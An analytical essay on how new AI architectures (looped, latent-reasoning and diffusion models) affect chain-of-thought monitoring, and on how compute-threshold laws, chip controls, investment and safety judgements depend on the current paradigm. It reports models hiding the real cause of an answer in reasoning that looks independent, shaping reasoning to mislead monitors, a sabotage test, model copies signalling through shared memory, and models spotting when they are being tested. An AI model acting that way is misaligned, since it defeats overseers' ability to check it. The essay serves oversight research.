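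Recurrent layers look alarming by this measure, since each token's state has to wait for the previous one, and the longest path grows with the length of the text. But the recurrent layers in current hybrids are a special case. In a simplified form, they update their state by $S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t$, and two updates in a row give

$$S_{t+1} = a_{t+1}a_t\,S_{t-1} + (a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1})$$

which has the same form as one update. A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it does with a sum, and get through 131,072 of them in 17 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Kimi K3 are only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, though they still find Kimi K3's extra depth somewhat concerning. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by their calculation.

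The two teams also differ over what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen's team leaves this to the user's judgement. Sheffield's team counts a token as readable if the model learned its meaning in pretraining and later training did not give it a radically different use. This lets anyone who knows the design and the training plan work out the depth before training starts, but a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable.

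### How latent reasoning works

The standard example of latent reasoning is Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta that replaces some of the written steps with "continuous thoughts":

1. The model reads the question in the ordinary way.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the vector that its last layer has produced.
3. It feeds this vector into the first layer as if it were the next token, and runs again.
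4. After a number of such steps, it goes back to writing text.

A vector can carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 115,000 bits. In an ordinary language model, choosing a token interrupts backpropagation, so gradients from later steps don't pass back through it. Gradients do pass through Coconut's vectors, so gradient descent can adjust each vector to be as useful as possible to the next step, and nothing keeps the vector close to human language.

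Recurrent depth, also called looping, is a milder change. The first few layers process the input, a block of middle layers runs several times on its own output, and the last layers then produce a token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that looping lets a transformer solve graph connectivity (whether a route exists between two points on a map) for inputs of any length, even if the number of loops grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Each loop can double the length of the routes the network detects, so ten loops are enough for routes of about a thousand steps.

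A looped model still writes tokens and can still write out its reasoning. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden calculation before each token just as extra layers do, so a bigger ordinary model could have the same effect. Published models also use few loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists one model with 3.5 billion weights that trained with an average of 32 loops, but the largest looped model it mentions has 20 billion weights and uses two loops.

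In a much riskier variant, the first loop on a new token could read the attention keys and values that the last loop stored on the previous token. Information would then flow from the top of the network back to the bottom without passing through text, so the opaque depth would grow with every token, as it does in Coconut.

### Whether people can decode the hidden steps

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best test so far of whether a transformer tool works on a different kind of model. It studies a diffusion language model adapted from the ordinary model Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises all of it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft and, for each position, an average of the representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It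 can therefore keep several options open for a word without showing them in the draft.

If those vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. In practice it usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the typical figure is about a third of that. Engels's team tried to read the vectors with the logit lens, a tool that translates a transformer's internal vectors into token probabilities. To test whether the translation left out anything the model needed, they kept only the eight most probable tokens at every position in every round and flattened the rest. The model scored as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. It also did so when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final text in that position or nearby. If the vectors count as readable, the depth falls to 1.1 times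 Gemma 4's.

The logit lens transferred with no measurable loss, which is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. DiffusionGemma still uses transformer layers, and its design pulls the vectors towards the representations of real tokens, which Coconut's does not. The eight tokens also kept their exact probabilities, which could in principle carry information that a person reading the words would miss. Sheffield and colleagues count weighted mixtures of tokens as unreadable and expect this kind of decoding to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that heavy training on rewards might make the vectors more opaque.

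An observer can read DiffusionGemma's successive drafts without necessarily seeing why one led to the next, because the model can change any word in any round and a later word can influence an earlier one. Even so, another model tasked with working out what DiffusionGemma had done succeeded about as often as it did with Gemma 4.

A developer might instead train a second model to translate hidden steps into ordinary sentences, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests. But if the translator earns reward whenever another network can rebuild the original vector from its text, an arbitrary code made of English words would earn as much reward as a true description. Sheffield's team therefore does not count such translations as readable when a system reasons through them.

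### Astra, and what depth leaves out

The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was partly a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's calculation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

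A factor of two may be less reassuring than it sounds. One estimate that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports, with low confidence, is that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without written reasoning. Doubling the layers would then multiply that length by

$$2^{\,\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6$$

MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, tested OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off and found that Astra could handle tasks about 7 times as long as GPT-4 could, and 4 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could. MBaert concludes that a model's stated depth is a poor guide to what it can do without writing out its reasoning. But doubling the depth would also produce roughly this result, if the estimate is right. Loops probably add less than new layers do, so the match could be a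 coincidence.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute said experts in circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Greenblatt worried that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later, whatever it is now.

OpenAI's own tests show that oversight has already become harder. In these tests, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to infer something about how the first did it. When monitors could see only the reasoning, they did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two kinds of test. In both, researchers had changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, and Astra's reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification instead of mentioning the change.

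Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking at controlling what its reasoning looks like. When researchers told the models to follow instructions such as avoiding certain words while they reasoned, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of chains of that length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model with this skill could more easily write reasoning that misleads a monitor, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text.

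OpenAI is "quite confident" that the change in control did not come from the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the wider decline, since GPT-4 could have been deeper than the models that came between it and Astra. Nobody outside the company can settle this yet. If OpenAI is right, models can become much harder to read without a paradigm shift. A new architecture should then be compared with the transformer of a few years from now, which may be a good deal harder to read than the one of 2025.

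### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability methods give similar insight. But all else is seldom equal, and Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power, which would give any company a reason to adopt them.

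OpenAI has said that it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but its statement doesn't specify the limit. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to do more. They would report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and outside experts would verify the figures. Companies would also publish the evidence they would need before using a less readable design. The experts wouldn't have to see the secret architecture, because staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

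A comment on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning) argues for commitments on both architecture and measured monitorability. Astra supports this, since it would have passed a rule about depth alone even though its reasoning had become less informative. Relying only on test scores could also miss a model that behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

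Developers might also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports improvements across several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It separates three ways monitoring fails: the text lacks the relevant information, the text has it but nobody can understand it, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. Latent reasoning can cause the first kind of failure, which a more capable monitor can't fix. It is unknown whether the improvements would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

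### Which methods depend on the architecture

Reading the chain of thought is one of several safety methods. The table lists common ones, starting with those that depend least on the model's internal workings. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a network's internal numbers, and circuit analysis traces which parts of the network carry out a given calculation.

| Method | What it needs | After a change of architecture |
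|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Control over the model's computers and permissions | Works as before |
| Incident reporting | People who notice and report harm | Works, but investigators may have less evidence |
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | The tests still run, but old results don't apply |
| Monitoring of actions | Actions that look harmful | Works for obvious harm |
| Probes | Internal numbers and labelled examples | Needs retraining and new checks |
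| Reading of reasoning | Reasoning that passes through text | Fails if the reasoning is latent |
| Circuit analysis | Detailed knowledge of particular layers | Has to start again for the new parts |

The top rows of the table are less independent than they look. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. One way to detect this is to check the chain of thought for statements that the model is probably being tested. If the reasoning is hidden, a good test result is harder to trust. The Hugging Face investigation also relied on written reasoning.

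If a new architecture hides its reasoning, the most natural fallback is to monitor its actions. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's software. Monitors that saw its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, and a strict monitor that saw both caught nearly every attempt. But in the ordinary tests, where the misbehaviour was often subtler, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. With only actions to monitor, overseers would therefore be fairly good at spotting obvious damage, such as a deleted database, but poor at spotting subtler problems, such as research that is slightly worse than it should be.

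Memory also affects which models can serve as monitors. Developers sometimes use a copy of a model to check the original, because it is equally capable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if the copies shared an unreadable memory, one could leave signals in it for the other. A copy without access to the memory would know less than the model it was checking. Using an older, trusted model as the monitor avoids the signalling problem, but the newer model must never learn from the monitor's scores, because it would in effect be practising how to fool the monitor.

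### How much alignment research would survive

The pessimistic view is that a new paradigm would make most current alignment work obsolete. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* acknowledges that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) based on written reasoning requires the leading AIs to keep resembling today's language models. In a study for the UK AI Security Institute, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on "contingent properties" of AI systems. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, including new architectures, and judged that possible replacements for current methods are still immature. If Byrnes is right about brain-like systems, the loss would go further, because developers could no longer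 build on the decency that models pick up from human text.

Some experimental evidence suggests that oversight methods can carry over to new architectures. Engels's team adapted a set of monitorability tests and an interpretability tool that others had made for ordinary language models, and both worked on DiffusionGemma. Google DeepMind's program for calculating opaque serial depth needs only a network's design, though users have to add formulas for operations it doesn't cover. Redwood's proposed stress tests, which give a model a normal task and a harmful side task to hide, would suit any system that can follow instructions.

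These two views are partly about different things. Procedures carry over much better than findings do. A team could rerun a set of refusal tests on a new architecture almost immediately, but it would have to establish again that a certain probe detects lying or that a certain kind of training makes a model honest. A developer under competitive pressure may not wait for those results. The evidence for easy transfer comes from a model that was closely related to the transformer and learned from human text. Most alignment research could probably be adapted to a change of that size with a few months' work. For a system that learned mainly from rewards and reasoned in vectors, access limits and action monitoring would still apply, but much of the rest would be in doubt. The experts whom Taylor's team interviewed disagreed about whether such latent reasoning will become dominant.

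### Designs that might be easier to oversee

A new design could also make oversight easier. The most concrete candidate is the mixture-of-experts model, which developers already use widely. Because it gets its capacity from many parallel sub-networks, it can have fewer layers than an ordinary transformer that does as much computation per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. A shallower model has to put more of its reasoning into text.

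This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their design had only 28 layers and they didn't train it, so nobody knows how capable it would be. In the Gemma 4 family, by contrast, the mixture-of-experts model is deeper than the larger ordinary model, with a calculated depth of 21,235 compared with 13,750. Having many experts evidently doesn't guarantee a shallow network, and a developer who wanted one would have to design for it.

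DiffusionGemma did as well with eight tokens per position as with the full vectors, so a developer could build that restriction in from the start and log every draft. The log would show overseers candidate words the model discarded, which an ordinary chain of thought doesn't. Overseers would still need a way to follow thousands of words changing at once, and training on rewards might teach the model to use the eight tokens as a code.

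## Planning and dependence under uncertain forecasts

Laws, data centres and office routines also depend on features of the current paradigm, and are slower to change than monitoring tools. Nobody can say whether or when a shift will come, so governments, investors and companies have to decide how much to spend on preparing for one.

### Laws that count operations

Legislators chose training compute as a way to identify the most capable AI models early. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must publish a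 transparency report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

Better algorithms steadily erode both lines. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gain in training efficiency at 3 to 6 times. If efficiency grows by a factor $g$ each year, performance that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take only $10^{25}$ after

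$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years, which is 2.1 years for $g=3$ and 1.3 for $g=6$. So within about two years, a developer could match a model at the Californian line while staying under the European one, without any paradigm shift. At the slower rate, a shift with the 7-fold gain that Ho's team estimated for the transformer would bring about 21 months of this erosion at once.

A much larger efficiency gain would be harder for the laws to handle, because highly capable models could fall below their compute thresholds. Byrnes's guess for training a brain-like AGI, about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. If a method's advantage grew with scale, however, the most capable models would still come from the largest training runs, and the thresholds would still cover them. The hypothetical design that breaks even with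 the transformer at $10^{20}$ operations would be less than four times as efficient at $10^{22}$ but almost 50 times as efficient at $10^{26}$.

Hooker (2024) set out the main criticisms in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, since small new models often beat much larger old ones. A count of training operations also excludes the computation a model uses while answering. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including the use of more computation while answering. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

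Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a crude proxy for risk but a good first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork. Regulators can use tests to decide which of the models above the threshold need stricter rules. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) add in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficient algorithms also help large developers, so those with the most compute will usually reach a dangerous capability first. This gives everyone else some time to prepare.

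This is a good reply for any method that the large laboratories adopt quickly, but it fails if a small group finds the method and keeps it secret. Both laws allow some correction. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But somebody has to notice the new method first, and a developer far below the threshold has no duty under these provisions to report it.

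### Rules that assume a fixed version

A model that keeps learning causes a different legal problem because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, European, British and American rules all assume a line between development and deployment, with most of the scrutiny before deployment. Documentation and a single audit each cover only one version of the model. If a learning system caused harm, investigators would also have to work out whether the harm came from the original training, the later learning or both, which would make liability harder to assign.

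SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but sets no numerical threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took $10^{25}$ operations and a company's private copy uses $10^{20}$ every night to learn from the day's work. Even if a regulator added all the nights together, the copy would take about 91 years to reach one third. Yet fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's refusals.

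A trigger based on behaviour, such as a drift limit, would make more sense here than one based on compute. The initiative also suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. This might be a few weeks for a model that learns every night, but evaluators don't yet have a good method for choosing the number.

### Export controls on chips

American controls on AI chips rest on the assumption that a rival needs large amounts of a particular kind of hardware. The October 2023 rules scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, the main limit under those rules. The US government has since allowed exports of some more powerful chips.

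A more efficient method would weaken the controls if they are meant to deny a rival particular capabilities, but not if they are meant to preserve a lead. Suppose a rival has a tenth as much compute as the leader, and a new method makes everybody seven times more efficient. The leader keeps its ten-to-one advantage, but the rival can now build anything that used to need up to seven times its compute. With a 1,000-fold gain, the controls would fail almost completely at denying it capabilities.

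If the gain grows with scale, the controls become more useful. Using the simple loss formula from the comparison of architectures, and ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove, the old-method budget that a new-method budget can match grows as

$$C_{\text{old}} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}}$$

The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the transformer and the LSTM have a ratio of 1.39. If the next architecture shift raised the exponent by the same factor, a tenfold lead in chips would give about the same advantage as a 24-fold lead did before the shift.

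New hardware could also weaken the controls because the 2023 rules covered chips with "digital processing units", and a lawyer could argue that an optical multiplier isn't one. This hardly matters yet, since Lightmatter's processor would score only about 1,050 under those rules even if each of its operations counted as 16 bits. But factories can make optical chips on older production lines, so a country that got them to work would depend less on the advanced chip-making machines also under export control.

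### What investors could lose

Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments. A critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes $500 billion in compute deals by Anthropic alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that such deals are ordinary business.

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. In 2025, Alphabet used six years and Meta five and a half, while Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI was advancing quickly. On a six-year schedule, a $30,000 chip would still be on the books at $15,000 after three years, and the owner would have to write off that amount if a paradigm shift then made the chip worthless.

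Lindy's law gives a rough idea of the expected loss. For the nine-year-old transformer, the chance of replacement around year $t$ has density $9/(9+t)^2$, and the share of the price still on the books is $1-t/6$. The expected write-off, as a share of the price, is then

$$\int_0^6 \frac{9}{(9+t)^2}\left(1-\frac{t}{6}\right)dt \approx 0.23$$

An expected loss of 23% would be enormous, but it would be that high only if every shift made all existing chips worthless, and most wouldn't. Kimi K3's recurrent layers run on ordinary AI chips, and so would many new learning rules. If one shift in ten made the chips worthless, the expected loss would be 2.3%. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, and many successor technologies could use them.

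Investors have already seen a small example of what can happen when a new method needs less compute. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and unusually cheap reasoning model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, but spending on data centres kept rising. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They note that larger models, and contests such as cyber-defence where both sides keep increasing their use, could use up much of the saving. A sudden 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would be more dangerous for investors, because compute prices could collapse before new uses appeared, and data-centre owners would still have to repay their loans.

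### Work built around one model

Companies that use AI have less money at stake than the builders of data centres, but many have arranged their work around a particular model. They write prompts that suit it, programs that read its output, and checks for its usual mistakes. A new architecture could require changes to all of these. For example, a program that displays an answer word by word would need rewriting for a diffusion model that revises a whole block of text at once.

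Continual learning would make it harder for a company to switch AI suppliers. The company can give its notes to another model, but it can't easily transfer what a model has learned over a year and stored in its weights. It would lose more by switching the better the system had learned the job.

Users who depend on a model can also lose access to it without any technical change. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the directive as the first known American use of export-control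 powers of this kind.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other companies' models could find the same software flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's objection to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. Whether or not the recall was justified, customers had no say in it and got no notice.

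Older Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A business that had kept its procedures working on Opus could carry on that night with somewhat worse results, while one that relied on what only Fable or Mythos could do had to stop or find another supplier. Access also returned unevenly, with over 100 American companies and federal agencies getting Mythos back in late June, before Fable returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

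According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Anthropic announced that it would route some of the restored Fable's routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Customers who had waited for Fable therefore had a reason to test their work again. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models. This may prevent another sudden withdrawal, but Bove describes a continuing risk that officials could turn off Anthropic's models again.

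### Safety judgements that rest on limited ability

A sudden gain in capability can also remove the basis for thinking that a system is safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

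A rough calculation shows why the reason for the judgement matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is able to cause one, that it tries, and that nobody stops it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries}\mid\text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped}\mid\text{tries})$$

Invented values of 1%, 10% and 50% multiply to a risk of 0.05%. If a new method raises the first value to 80% without making the model more malicious or the safeguards weaker, the risk becomes 80 times higher, at 4%. In practice the safeguards would probably also become less effective, since a more capable model is harder to stop.

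Evaluators also rely on trends to judge what a model can do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Partly because the results looked like a roughly normal step beyond earlier models, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For the first strong model from a new paradigm, evaluators would have no such series of earlier models for comparison.

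Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also depends on continuity. Its argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it also draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A different learning rule would make experience with earlier models much less informative, even if the new system did well on every existing test. Greenblatt estimates a 10% chance of a sudden jump of two years' progress before AI automates AI research, which suggests that safety assessments should at least state how large a jump would invalidate them.

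### What preparation is worth

Let $V$ be the value of an organisation's safeguards, $p$ the chance of a shift, $d$ the share of the value that a shift would destroy, and $r$ the share of that loss that preparation could recover. Preparation is then worth up to

$$B = p\,d\,r\,V$$

Lindy's law gives a 36% chance that something replaces the transformer within five years. If a shift would destroy half the safeguards' value and preparation could recover 30% of the loss, preparation is worth up to $0.36 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 5.4% of the safeguards' value. With a 10% chance of a shift, it is worth up to 1.5%. If the safeguards are worth $200 million to a company, preparation is worth up to $10.8 million at the 36% chance and $3 million at the 10% chance.

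The 50% and the 30% are assumptions, and nobody has measured either. Under these assumptions, planners need a better forecast of timing only if preparation costs between 1.5% and 5.4% of the value at stake. Preparation is worth buying at either probability if it costs less than that, and at neither if it costs more. If it costs 3%, for example, the chance of a shift has to be at least 20%.

One problem with the sum is that $p$ and $d$ have to refer to the same set of events, and the historical dates don't guarantee that they do. The 36% is the chance of a change as large as the arrival of the transformer, which might leave most safeguards intact, as the smaller change in Kimi K3 did. It doesn't include continual learning, which could ruin many safeguards without replacing the transformer.

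A shift could also raise the value at stake. If it doubled the harm that safeguards had to prevent, the 5.4% would become 10.8% of today's value. Averages are also a poor guide when some losses are permanent. A shift that is certain to destroy half the safeguards has the same expected loss as one with an even chance of destroying all or none of them, but most people would do more to avoid the second if total failure could be catastrophic.

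Waiting also has some value. If two-thirds of shifts gave enough warning for people to prepare after the first signs, only the remaining third would justify preparing in advance, and the limit would fall from 5.4% to 1.8%.

The calculation also treats preparation as a single purchase. Suppose a programme costs 4% of the value at stake, and its first half recovers 20% of the loss and its second half another 10%. The whole programme is worth 5.4%, which is more than it costs, but the second half costs 2% and adds only 1.8%, so the organisation should fund only the first half.

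### The case against hedging

Some people would object to spending even 1%, because present systems need the work more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. She describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. A researcher who leaves this work to study an architecture that doesn't exist may be giving up valuable safety research and gaining nothing in return.

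The history of failed candidates supports the objection. A safety programme built around capsule networks in 2018 would have produced careful answers about systems that almost nobody ended up using. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Safety work on a future design could also speed up its arrival, since someone trying to make brain-like AGI safe may learn much about how to build it.

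I find this argument convincing as a reason not to do detailed work on designs that may never appear, but much less convincing as a reason not to take measures that need few resources and also help with present systems. METR's finding supports both points, because the gaps in safeguards for existing models are large enough to deserve most of the effort, and a jump in capability is one of the things that would expose them.

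### Choosing what to prepare

Measures that don't depend on the model's internal workings should therefore come first. Limits on what an agent can access, secure storage of weights, incident reports and the ability to restore an earlier version are useful whether or not a paradigm shift happens. They would have to be strict enough for a system more capable than the current one, so they are more expensive than they sound.

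A research organisation also has to decide how to divide its people. Suppose the value of research grows with the square root of the effort, that work on transformers is useless after a shift, and that work on alternatives is useless without one. The best share for alternatives is then

$$x = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

which is 24% if $p$ is 36% but only about 1% if $p$ is 10%. Both figures are too neat, because transformers will need safety research for years before any shift is complete, and some methods will carry over. A small share, perhaps a tenth, seems defensible. The best use of it is probably to test existing tools on real alternatives, as Engels's team did with DiffusionGemma, because the results arrive quickly and show which tools transfer.

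Planners can use early-warning signs to postpone the more expensive measures. The signs are useful only if people agree beforehand what each one should trigger. The table gives examples based on the evidence about particular kinds of shift.

| Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A new design's loss falls faster with compute than the transformer's at several scales | Evaluate it before any frontier-scale run |
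| The price of a fixed test score falls 50-fold in a year, against about 5 to 13 times recently | Review compute thresholds and chip controls |
| A small system learns many unrelated skills from little data | Require reporting below the compute thresholds |
| A leading product updates its weights separately for each customer | Compare samples of the copies with the tested original |
| A model solves long problems without writing out its reasoning | Stop relying on the chain of thought in safety assessments |

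Most alarms would be false. A 36% chance over five years is about 8.5% a year. Suppose a sign appears in the year before 80% of shifts, but also in 10% of other years. When it appears, the chance of a shift in the following year is

$$\frac{0.085 \times 0.8}{0.085 \times 0.8 + 0.915 \times 0.1} \approx 43\%$$

If the five-year chance is 10%, the answer is about 15%. That is high enough to justify extra tests or a short delay, but probably too low for a company to abandon an expensive model. The first responses should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse.

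People may also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data and published its review in November, almost four months after that date. During a fast shift, a warning that took four months to interpret might come too late.

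Companies can also change the agreed response. The critic whose list appears in Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when forecasts are this uncertain, but outsiders can't plan around a promise that the company may revise when it becomes hard to keep. An outside body that could enforce the response would make the warning more useful.

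The obvious precaution for users is a second supplier. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to lead to standard services and interchangeable suppliers, at least for work that today's models can already do. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 2% of the time for its own reasons, and all are unavailable another 1% of the time for a shared reason. A user with one supplier then has no service about 3% of the time. A second supplier cuts that to about 1.04%, and a third barely lowers it further.

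The June withdrawal shows how the same problem might affect several suppliers at once. Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Customers with contracts at three American laboratories would then face this problem with all of them. An open-weight model on a company's own computers is a better fallback, since nobody can withdraw it remotely, though it may be less capable.

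Some work also needs people who can do it without AI. After a year or two of relying on a model, staff may have forgotten more of the job than expected. A hospital or a bank could switch off its main model for a day, move the work to the fallback and record what goes wrong.
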